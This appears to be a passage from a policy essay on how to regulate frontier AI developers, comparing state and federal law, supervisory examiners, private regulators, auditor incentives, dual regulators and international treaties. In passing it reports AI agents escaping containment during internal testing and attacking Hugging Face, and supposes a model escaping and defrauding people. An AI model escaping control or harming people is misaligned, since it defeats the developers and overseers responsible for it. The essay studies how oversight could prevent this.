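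If Congress had copied SB 53 into federal law in 2025 and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits in 2026. The FRONTIER Act is based heavily on state laws, so barring stricter ones early would also have left it with less to draw on. In banking, federal pre-emption of state mortgage laws led even some lenders it did not cover to make riskier loans.

As written in July, the FRONTIER Act was stricter than any of the state laws it would have overridden, but its protections might have come late or gone unenforced. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and a very large developer could have waited up to a year after the first suitable licence before hiring one. Even if everyone had met their deadlines, the developer could have gone 18 months without a verifier. States could not have filled the gap with their own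 verification rules.

Having several enforcers gives some protection against one that fails to act. Suppose the federal government and three states each had a 50% chance of pursuing a violation, independently of the others. The federal government alone would miss half of the violations, while the four together would miss only about 6%. Companies worry because additional enforcers also make wrongful cases more likely. If each enforcer had a 5% chance of wrongly pursuing a law-abiding company, the chance that at least one of the four would do so is about 19%. Both differences are smaller where the enforcers depend on the same evidence or face the same lobbying.

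The FRONTIER Act was meant to combine a single rule with several enforcers. Trahan's office said that sharing enforcement with state attorneys general would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But under the section on verifiers, if the US attorney general sued a company over a violation, a state could not start its own case against the company over the same violation, and a court would have to pause any case the state had already brought. The state's case would resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient attorney general could therefore sue, agree to a small penalty and prevent the states from pursuing the violation. The states also could not make up for weak rules, because they would be enforcing the minimum requirements written by the Under Secretary.

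### Why did the states go first?

A simple free-rider model predicts that the federal government would act before California, because California would consider only the harm to its own residents, which is about 0.5% of the world's total if harm falls evenly per person. New York and Illinois would have even less reason to act, since they have about 0.24% and 0.15% of the world's people.

However, a state also weighs only its own share of the costs. Suppose a disclosure law costs five developers $10 million each per year, and Californian employees, shareholders and taxpayers bear a fifth of the total. Californians would lose $10 million a year, so the law would be worthwhile for them if it prevented about $2 billion of expected harm worldwide each year. If New Yorkers bore only 2% of the cost, or $1 million, the law would be worthwhile for them at about $400 million. New York counts half as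 much of the harm as California does, but it would pass the law more readily because people elsewhere would bear almost all of the cost. This may help explain why Illinois and New York, which are home to few of the largest developers, passed such laws, and why Utah came close.

Politics also made it easier for the states to act. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three, and none needed the 60% majority that most bills need in the US Senate. Legislators could also earn credit with voters for regulating AI. Hendrix cites a survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate it. Opposing the White House did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary is weak evidence, though, since voters may have had other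 reasons to prefer him.

The states also learned from one another. New York revised RAISE to look more like SB 53, which saved work for its officials and for developers. Callander and Harstad's model predicts this kind of copying when one district has already run the experiment.

The theory does better at explaining how strict the laws are. California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models. The requirements that survived were mostly for disclosure, which costs developers little and is unlikely to drive them away. Free-riding would produce this result, but so would lobbying, and the public record does not clearly show which was responsible. A better test would be a rule that imposed large costs on a state's own developers mainly to protect people elsewhere, such as strict containment of models during internal testing. California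 is the state best placed to pass such a rule, but it has not done so.

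## Can a regulator be designed to resist pressure?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose how they manage risk, but not to get state approval before releasing a model. A stricter system would need someone to judge whether a developer has done enough, and the developer would have good reason to pressure that person. The main proposals differ on who should make the judgement, who should pay for it and who should be able to stop a release.

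Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month. A required test measures how often the model gives a beginner usable help with a biological weapon. The limit is one attempt in 100, and this model gives such help in four. Fixing the problem would take two months and cost $300 million in lost sales, so the developer would gain a lot if somebody found a reason to overlook the result.

### Examiners with access and discretion

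In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes that public officials supervise developers, with the power to see inside a company and decide how to respond to what they find. A law would require developers to accept supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Examiners could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They might begin with informal advice, but in serious cases they could delay a release, order changes to a model or revoke a licence.

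Supervision mainly addresses the regulator's ignorance. Fixed rules go out of date, and companies learn to satisfy their wording, whereas an examiner can ask for something the company did not expect. Examiners would also see unreleased models, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends such broad powers only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion.

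Some advocates want supervision to be continuous, with a permanent team for each developer. The largest American banks already have such teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banking groups. Banks of that size send their supervisors daily and weekly reports, and the supervisors investigate particular subjects in more depth. Assigning 20 examiners to each of five frontier developers would take 100 people and, at $500,000 each, cost $50 million a year. That is more than three times the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, but very little compared with what the developers spend.

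In the example, examiners would probably find the failed weapons test in the developer's own records, so the company could not quietly leave it out of a report. The company could still argue that the test was unrealistic, and might be right. If the examiners disagreed, it could appeal to the head of the agency, or warn the White House that a delay would help China. These appeals could work because an official with discretion to delay a release can also choose to allow it.

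Supervision also puts officials in regular contact with people who earn more and know more than they do. To guard against this, bank and nuclear regulators can move examiners to a different company at least every five years and make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. They can also have one team examine the same issue at every company, which makes it easier to notice when an examiner has been too lenient with one company.

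Publishing the agency's reasons would help too. Supervisors usually promise confidentiality so that companies will be candid, but this makes it hard for outsiders to tell leniency from good judgement. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it allowed a release after a failed test, leaving out trade secrets and details useful to an attacker.

Rotating examiners and restricting their later employment both have drawbacks. A new examiner might need months to understand a laboratory, which could have released another model by then. If an examiner earns $250,000 and could earn $1 million in the industry, a two-year ban on moving there costs the examiner up to $1.5 million, so fewer good people would apply. The evidence from banking supports rotation better than employment bans, since Haselmann and colleagues linked local officials to leniency but Agarwal and colleagues found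 no revolving-door effect. Neither safeguard would do much about a president who wanted a model released and could replace the head of the agency.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

Governments may struggle to hire enough good examiners at any salary they are willing to pay. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose requiring developers to buy regulation from private firms instead. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the developers these firms would regulate.

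Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would decide on an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at a bank. It would license private regulators that could show they achieved it, and every company in the industry would have to hire one. The private regulators would choose their own methods, and Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage better ones, including automated monitoring. They propose this because legislatures and agencies cannot easily turn their goals into technical requirements, and leaving that work to industry standards bodies lets private companies make choices that voters should control.

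This works best when the government can count the outcomes. A bank handles so many payments that its fraud rate would soon show whether its regulator was any good, but AI catastrophes are too rare to judge a regulator this way. Suppose the industry has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year under a careful regulator and a 2% chance under a careless one. The careless regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, compared with 95% for the careful one. The government would have to judge regulators by something else, such as their safety tests. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that the government would then have to run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work.

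After the failed weapons test, the private regulator would have to tell a customer to give up $300 million in sales. If the regulator served all five frontier developers, that customer might provide a fifth of its income. The regulator could let the company repeat the test with easier questions, and the government might not find out unless it checked.

Ball, who fears that a central regulator would protect threatened professions, proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also prefers to regulate whole companies rather than individual models, because developers now update models almost weekly. A company-wide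 standard could cover internal research and testing as well as products.

Ball's protection does not cover a developer's own accidents. He accepts that OpenAI could, and probably should, be liable if one of its models escaped during a test and defrauded people. His scheme would therefore leave Hugging Face free to sue OpenAI. However, the main reward for joining has little to do with containment, so a private body would have to require members to contain their models well. The developer with the failed weapons test could also leave the scheme, release the model and risk being sued.

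Competing bodies may try to attract members by being lenient. In Thomas's account of this kind of private governance, however, a serious lapse by one member could lead the government to revoke the whole body's certification, and every member would then lose its legal protection. Members would therefore have reason to watch one another and avoid careless partners. But the scheme is also meant to allow small specialist bodies, and a developer in a body with only one or two other members would have few peers to restrain it.

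### An industry body with a government above it

Thomas, a Harvard law student writing in Lawfare, would rather adapt a model from American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that every brokerage firm must join, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can approve, change or reverse those rules. In Thomas's version, Congress would create a new supervising agency for AI and require large developers to join a self-regulatory organisation built out of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

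Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency had to approve. The organisation could change a safety test immediately, and the agency would have a period in which to suspend the change. Members' fees would fund market salaries for staff.

Thomas mainly wants to stop developers from neglecting safety to keep up with one another. Compulsory membership would hold them all to the same standard, and a statute would let rivals agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law.

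He works through an example much like the failed weapons test. The organisation would demand more tests and could block the release if the results were inadequate. If the developer went ahead anyway, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the company. If the organisation did nothing, the agency could sue. But the developer might already have influenced the test, because staff on loan from the laboratories would sit on the committees that write the rules. The rivals on the board might be lenient because their own models could fail next, or harsh because a delay would win them customers.

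Finance gives some reason to worry that a self-regulator's members will protect their shared interests. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. After this became public in 1994, the SEC required seats for the public on governing boards. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter article, cites research by Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found only 18 sanctions against investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. Tuch called this a failure of self-regulation, although the number alone doesn't show how much misconduct FINRA missed.

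Thomas notes that an AI self-regulator would have perhaps a dozen members. A government agency could watch them closely, but each would have far more political influence than an ordinary brokerage firm. All of them would also benefit from quick releases, so the self-regulator would need firm supervision on release timing.

### What happened to Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a gentler version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He called for a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test frontier models with help from government agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

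The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Fortune (2026) called it politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing system and might accept a voluntary start. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

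During the voluntary phase, the developer in the example could release its model after failing the weapons test. Even if it wanted to cooperate, the 30-day review would end before the two-month repair was finished. The plan also barely covers accidents during testing, since a review just before release comes after much of the dangerous work.

Tech Trenches identifies three places where developers could influence the body: its funding, its tests and the threshold that decides which models it covers. FINRA, which collected about $959 million in regulatory revenue from member firms in 2024, has the same funding problem. However, industry funding is less dangerous when companies cannot withhold the money or take it elsewhere. In a voluntary scheme, a developer whose model failed a test could retaliate by paying less, but it could not do so if Congress imposed a levy based on each developer's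 spending.

The tests are a more serious weakness. Hassabis proposes developing them in consultation with the laboratories at first, and giving the body its own secret tests only later. A developer that knows what the questions are like can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. Tech Trenches calls for independent tests from the start, written by the body's own engineers.

The threshold needs frequent revision because training keeps getting more efficient. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million to match in three years. If the threshold stayed the same, small companies would face tests designed for the largest ones. Hassabis promises regular updates and would exempt models below the frontier, but large developers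 might welcome delays. Thomas is less concerned, because frontier training already costs billions and compliance would add little to that barrier to entry.

Independent directors could push for better tests and timely updates. TechCentral describes a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis wrote only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. An independent majority could matter in a close vote on a model that failed its tests.

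The plan no longer includes federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House order to create a federally overseen body did not win enough support within the administration. The three companies now intend to set up the authority themselves. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

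The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its founders have not said how it would enforce them. Without a statute it could not make other developers join, and an agreement among its members to delay models might break antitrust law. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

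### Who picks the auditor?

California has chosen to involve private auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. The version of SB 813 that Thomas described in April would have created a state commission to set standards and license the verifiers. Verification would have been voluntary, and companies that passed could have gained some protection from liability. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

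The table compares these designs, using the April version of SB 813.

| Design | Sets the standard | Inspects | Pays | Can stop a release | Main failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervision | Agency | Agency's examiners | Taxpayers or a levy | Agency | Officials who know too little |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes | Licensed private regulator | Developer | Private regulator | Outdated rules and unaccountable standards |
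| Ball's opt-in scheme | Private body | Private body | Developer | Nobody, but the developer can lose its legal protection | A slow or captured central regulator |
| Thomas's industry body | Industry body, subject to an agency | Industry body or outside auditors | Members' fees | Industry body or agency | The race between developers |
| Hassabis's body | Standards body | Standards body and federal agencies | Mostly industry | Nobody at first | Untested releases |
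| SB 813 | State commission | Licensed verifier | Developer | Nobody | A shortage of public expertise |

In several of these designs, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Suppose two licensed auditors each charge $10 million. The strict one finds a fault that delays the release in 30% of its audits, and the lenient one does so in 10%. If a delay costs the developer $200 million, the strict auditor costs it $70 million on average and the lenient one $30 million. The strict auditor would lose the contract even if it worked for free, because the expected delays alone would cost $60 million. It would have to become more lenient to keep its customers.

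Now suppose each fault that the lenient auditor misses causes an average of $500 million in harm. Choosing that auditor adds $100 million of expected harm and saves the developer $40 million. A developer that expected to pay more than 40% of the harm would choose the strict auditor without a rule requiring it. Protecting certified developers from liability can therefore backfire, because it removes a reason to choose a strict auditor.

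Government licensing removes some of the danger. It can exclude auditors who lack expertise or own shares in their clients, and the rest have a licence they could lose. If leniency earns an auditor an extra $10 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $50 million, leniency is unprofitable when the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 20%. The government could create that risk by repeating about a fifth of the audits, if a repeat always exposed a lenient auditor and the auditor always lost its licence as a result. Repeating only a fifth of the audits partly answers Thomas's objection about duplicated work, but the government would still need some experts of its own.

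However, a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed auditor, and the industry could lobby the officials who grant and revoke licences. Those officials would also find it hard to punish an auditor if only two or three firms could do the work, since closing one might leave a developer with no auditor or give the remaining firms more business than they could handle.

If the government assigned auditors, developers could not choose their own. The best evidence that this helps comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor,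 who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. A second inspector can check a pollution reading far more easily than a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. Still, the experiment suggests that auditors respond strongly to who chooses, pays and checks them. An assigned AI auditor might also hope for later consulting work from the same developer, so the law would need to restrict such work too.

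The companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors. This could produce useful reports, but it has the same weakness as the Gujarat system before the experiment.

### Evaluators inside the company

An ordinary auditor tends to arrive after a company has made its main decisions. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to follow the work as it happens. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. An evaluator inside OpenAI that summer might have noticed the warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on before the Hugging Face attack.

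Embedded evaluators would face some of the same pressures as public examiners, with less legal protection. If the developer can end the arrangement at any time, an evaluator who expects to write a damaging report has to consider that it may be their last. The companies' promise to embed evaluators would be stronger if evaluators could report directly to a regulator and keep their access for a fixed period. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports dated commitments for the accord, but the companies have not yet made similar ones for embedded evaluators. The accord's auditors could do some of the same work, but only if they had access before and during risky tests.

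### Would a second regulator help?

Since each design is vulnerable to pressure somewhere, one answer is to let two bodies investigate the same developer. If the first ignored the failed weapons test, the second might act on it. But each might also do less work, believing the other would find whatever it missed.

Suppose a diligent regulator catches 80% of the failures that developers try to hide. Two diligent regulators working independently would catch 96%. If each relied on the other and caught only 50%, together they would catch 75%, less than one diligent regulator would catch alone. The table adds a 30% chance that the industry captures a regulator, which then catches nothing.

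| Chance of catching a hidden failure | One diligent regulator | Two that rely on each other | Two diligent regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capture | 80% | 75% | 96% |
| Each captured independently, 30% chance | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Both captured together, 30% chance | 56% | 53% | 67% |

Two regulators that rely on each other do slightly better than one, but only when capture is a serious risk and is unlikely to affect both. Two diligent regulators do better than one in every case, although their advantage shrinks if the same lobbying captures both. Two federal agencies whose heads answer to the same president would offer less protection than a federal agency and a state attorney general. Thomas's industry body and supervising agency fall in between, because developers would lobby both but have board seats on only one.

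American banking offers some support for overlapping regulators, because supervision seems to have softened when federal examiners stopped joining state examiners at every inspection. But Washington Mutual's two federal supervisors still acted too late.

Clear duties would make it harder for either body to leave the work to the other. One could carry out the regular inspections, while the other repeated a random sample of the tests without telling the first which ones. If both published their results, a large disagreement would show that at least one of them had made a mistake or not tested thoroughly.

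If two bodies could each block a release, they would also delay more safe models by mistake, just as extra enforcers would bring more wrongful cases. Giving a second body access to developers' secrets would give hackers another target, a risk that Wills raises even for a single supervisor. The second body could do much of its job with narrower powers. It could inspect the evidence on the developer's premises, publish its disagreement and require the first regulator to reconsider within a fixed number of days. An official who wanted to overlook the failed weapons test would then have to defend that choice in public, though this would not guarantee a better decision.

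## Could an international regulator do what national ones cannot?

Two American regulators that checked each other's work would still answer only to Americans, who would suffer about 4% of the world's harm if it fell evenly per person. A regulator that answered to every country could weigh all of the harm, so the theoretical case for centralisation is strongest at the international level. But nobody can impose a law on the United States or China as Congress can on California. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that no country has to join a treaty and any member can leave.

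### Why would a country join?

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models identical countries that each decide whether to exercise restraint for the common good. For frontier AI, restraint could mean making developers accept costly safety measures. Suppose there are ten countries, and each country's restraint costs it 10 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. A country acting alone would lose 6, so none does, although its restraint would be worth 40 to the world. If all ten restrained their developers, each would gain 40 at a cost of 10, leaving it 30 better off.

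Barrett assumes that treaty members choose whatever is best for them as a group and then keep their word. Each country remains free to stay out.

| Countries that restrain | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider | What a member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 0, because the other stops too |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 12, because the other three carry on |
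| 10 | 30 | – | 36, because the other nine carry on |

Only a group of three is stable. If one of the three left, the remaining two would each pay 10 for benefits worth 8, so they would give up and the leaver would get nothing. In a group of four, a member that left would get 12 for free instead of 6, because the other three would still gain from carrying on. The world's total gain is therefore 90 out of a possible 300.

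More countries will stay in a treaty when it achieves less. If restraint gave each country a benefit of only 1.05, no group smaller than ten would be worth forming. All ten would then join and stay, because the treaty would collapse if any of them left, but their total gain would be only 5. Barrett concludes that some 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small. If nearly every country signed a treaty on AI, that might therefore be a sign that the treaty requires very little.

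He also finds that free-riding limits cooperation more than cheating does. The worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, so a threat strong enough to stop it leaving will also stop it breaking the rules. This holds only if the other members can detect violations. A government that secretly let a laboratory skip its containment tests would keep the benefits of membership, so an AI treaty would need inspectors as well as penalties.

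### When few countries have developers to restrain

Nearly every country burns fuel, but most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. If only three of the ten countries hosted developers, those three would form a stable group, and the countries outside it would have no developers to restrain. If four countries hosted developers, one of the four would stay out.

With two hosts, each would lose 2 by restraining its developers, while the other eight countries would gain 8 each. Those eight could compensate the hosts by contributing 1 each. Each host would then receive 4 and be 2 better off overall, and each contributor would be 7 better off. However, every contributor would prefer the others to pay, so countries would free-ride on each other's payments instead of each other's restraint.

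Differences between countries don't generally solve the problem. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) study countries that differ in how much global pollution harms them and find that this does not make the stable group any larger. An advantage in the case of AI is that a country without developers has nothing to restrain, but this could change. If the countries that host developers agreed to strict rules, another country could offer cheap electricity and lax supervision to a laboratory that wanted to leave.

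Competition between the hosts also changes the incentives, because a country loses less by holding back when its rival does too. Suppose each of two hosts loses 3 by holding back if both do, but 10 if it does so alone. Each host's restraint is again worth 4 to each of them. If both hold back, each gains 5 overall (4 + 4 − 3). If one breaks the agreement, it gets 4 from the other's restraint plus whatever it gains from taking the lead. The agreement therefore holds only if the lead is worth less than 1.

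Even if the lead is worth nothing, a country that holds back alone loses 6, so each host would need to be at least 86% sure that the other was complying. Inspection could make them that sure, and the agreement would then need little enforcement. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, finds that countries struggle to enforce agreements but coordinate fairly easily when it suits them all. But American officials such as Clayton seem to value the lead highly, and a country that values it highly will be tempted to break the agreement however well inspectors verify compliance.

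### Chips and market access as penalties

Members could also penalise countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty.

In the ten-country example, suppose each member's trade ban reduces an outsider's payoff by 1. With three members, an outsider would get 9 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it would stay out. With seven members, it would get 21 by staying out and 22 by joining, so it would join. The penalty therefore works only once the treaty has enough members. *Boon or Bane?* (2018) similarly finds that trade sanctions in climate agreements might bring in every country only after a sufficiently large coalition has formed.

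The treaty could avoid this problem by taking effect only once seven countries had signed, so that early signatories would risk nothing. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause may secure full cooperation, in which case no country has to restrict trade.

Making the threat of a ban credible is harder, because a ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Eichner and Pethig (2015) model an embargo on countries that stay out of a climate agreement and find that it can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the embargo would stabilise the agreement if countries believed the threat, but they have no reason to believe it. Payments between members can sometimes make the threat credible.

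A small group of countries could have much more leverage over AI than over most goods. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, and American companies design many of them. If these three governments acted together, they could cut off an outsider's access to the best hardware even if most countries had not joined them.

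A penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining would end it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States restricts these chips to stay ahead, so making Chinese laboratories safer would not restore China's access. China is also trying to build its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy and was probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat of withholding chips will remain powerful for some time, but each use of it gives China more reason to become self-sufficient.

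### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has come closest to building an international regulator for frontier AI. Its 27 members have given the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

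Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe up to €1.5 billion.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, after meeting its scientific advisers, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes of their agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the requests covered security, outside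 evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a developer after an escape but could not require better containment beforehand.

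Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal cases against both companies that month or in January. Its sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be a broader reading of the law. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was studying the companies' replies. It is too early to say whether the Commission is willing to use its full powers, and industry pressure has already helped delay other parts of the Act.

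The Commission also asked whether the attacks had affected organisations based in the EU. That is a natural question for a European regulator, but it suggests that harm elsewhere counts for less. Germany has 1% of the world's people and the EU about 5.5%, so an EU regulator would consider harm to far more people than a German one would, but would still leave out most of the world.

Other countries would find this arrangement hard to copy. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, and national courts must follow the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can sue a government in that court for ignoring EU law, and a company can challenge its fine there. The European Central Bank's supervision of large banks relies on the same legal system. Member states built this system over decades, and they accept it as part of a much larger bargain that includes access to a single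 market. A new AI treaty would have no such courts, and a country unhappy with one decision could leave without giving up anything else.

The Commission has power over American companies because they want to sell in Europe. It can therefore act without Washington's consent, but doing so invites retaliation. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg notes that formal cases could increase the tension. If the Commission backed down to protect European exports, no member state could enforce the same rules in its place.

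### One international body or several?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other treaties to assess the case for a central body. Such a body can stop different agreements from working against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut such gases. AI bodies could conflict in the same way if one promoted open-weight models to help poorer countries and another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading. A single body is also cheaper for small countries and charities, which cannot send experts to many separate meetings.

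The drawback is that international agreements can take years to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Frontier developers would release many generations of models in that time, and a treaty that set its thresholds at the start of the talks could be out of date when it took effect.

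Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, which closely matches Barrett's result. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. They see a risk of capture in both central and fragmented systems, because lobbyists can focus on a single central body, while only the powerful can attend every meeting of a fragmented system. They conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could do better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace.

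*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) asks which tasks need an international body. It judges nine policy areas by four tests: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to escape the rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to act, and whether national systems need to work together. It finds a strong case for internationalising model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and a weaker one for data privacy and reducing bias. This is close to what the theory of federalism recommends within a country. The paper does not settle who should be able to stop a release, which is the power governments are least likely to give up.

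National rules still differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all the governments it studied address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in almost everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description. Even for a modest agreement to share test results, governments would first have to agree on which models to include.

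### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization. National governments would regulate companies, and the organization would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. The proposal is based partly on the body that audits countries' oversight of aviation and partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

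Members would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. These are the penalties Barrett's model requires. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the organisation could start with a few major countries, and that the trade bans would then give others a reason to join. Each government would keep its own agency, courts and methods, so joining would be easier to accept than handing over a licensing power.

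The bans might be hard to apply because almost any car or shirt could soon have AI somewhere in its supply chain. Customs officers would then either stop nearly everything or need a narrower rule. Cihon and colleagues note that fear of conflict with World Trade Organization rules has led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures, and AI negotiators might do the same. An import ban would also have little effect on a laboratory that used a dangerous model only internally, although a ban on chips would affect it.

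The organisation would find it hardest to act against a powerful member that failed inspection. If American officials thought it unrealistic to take over Arkansas's pollution programme, refusing to certify the United States or China would be far harder, because the other members would have to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies. The proposal also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. This exclusion makes agreement more likely, but it would let a government avoid inspection by moving risky work into its military or intelligence programmes.

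Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects smaller clubs of countries with similar interests to form. In this account, governments use AI, privacy and intellectual-property rules to compete with one another, while companies try to exploit that competition. If rules differ too much, companies face fragmentation costs but can also engage in regulatory arbitrage. Harmonising rules within a club reduces both problems for its members. But Lancieri also sees pressure towards isolationism, because the stakes are high and countries' interests differ.

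A club of cautious countries could share inspectors and set joint conditions for selling in their markets. But the countries most willing to join are usually those that would have acted carefully anyway. If the least careful developer is in a country outside the club, the members are as exposed as before unless they can impose a penalty that its government cares about.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

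In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems and require audits. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, founded in 1957, and its inspectors check that none has gone missing. Rival governments accept these inspections, so secrecy and sovereignty do not rule out an international inspectorate.

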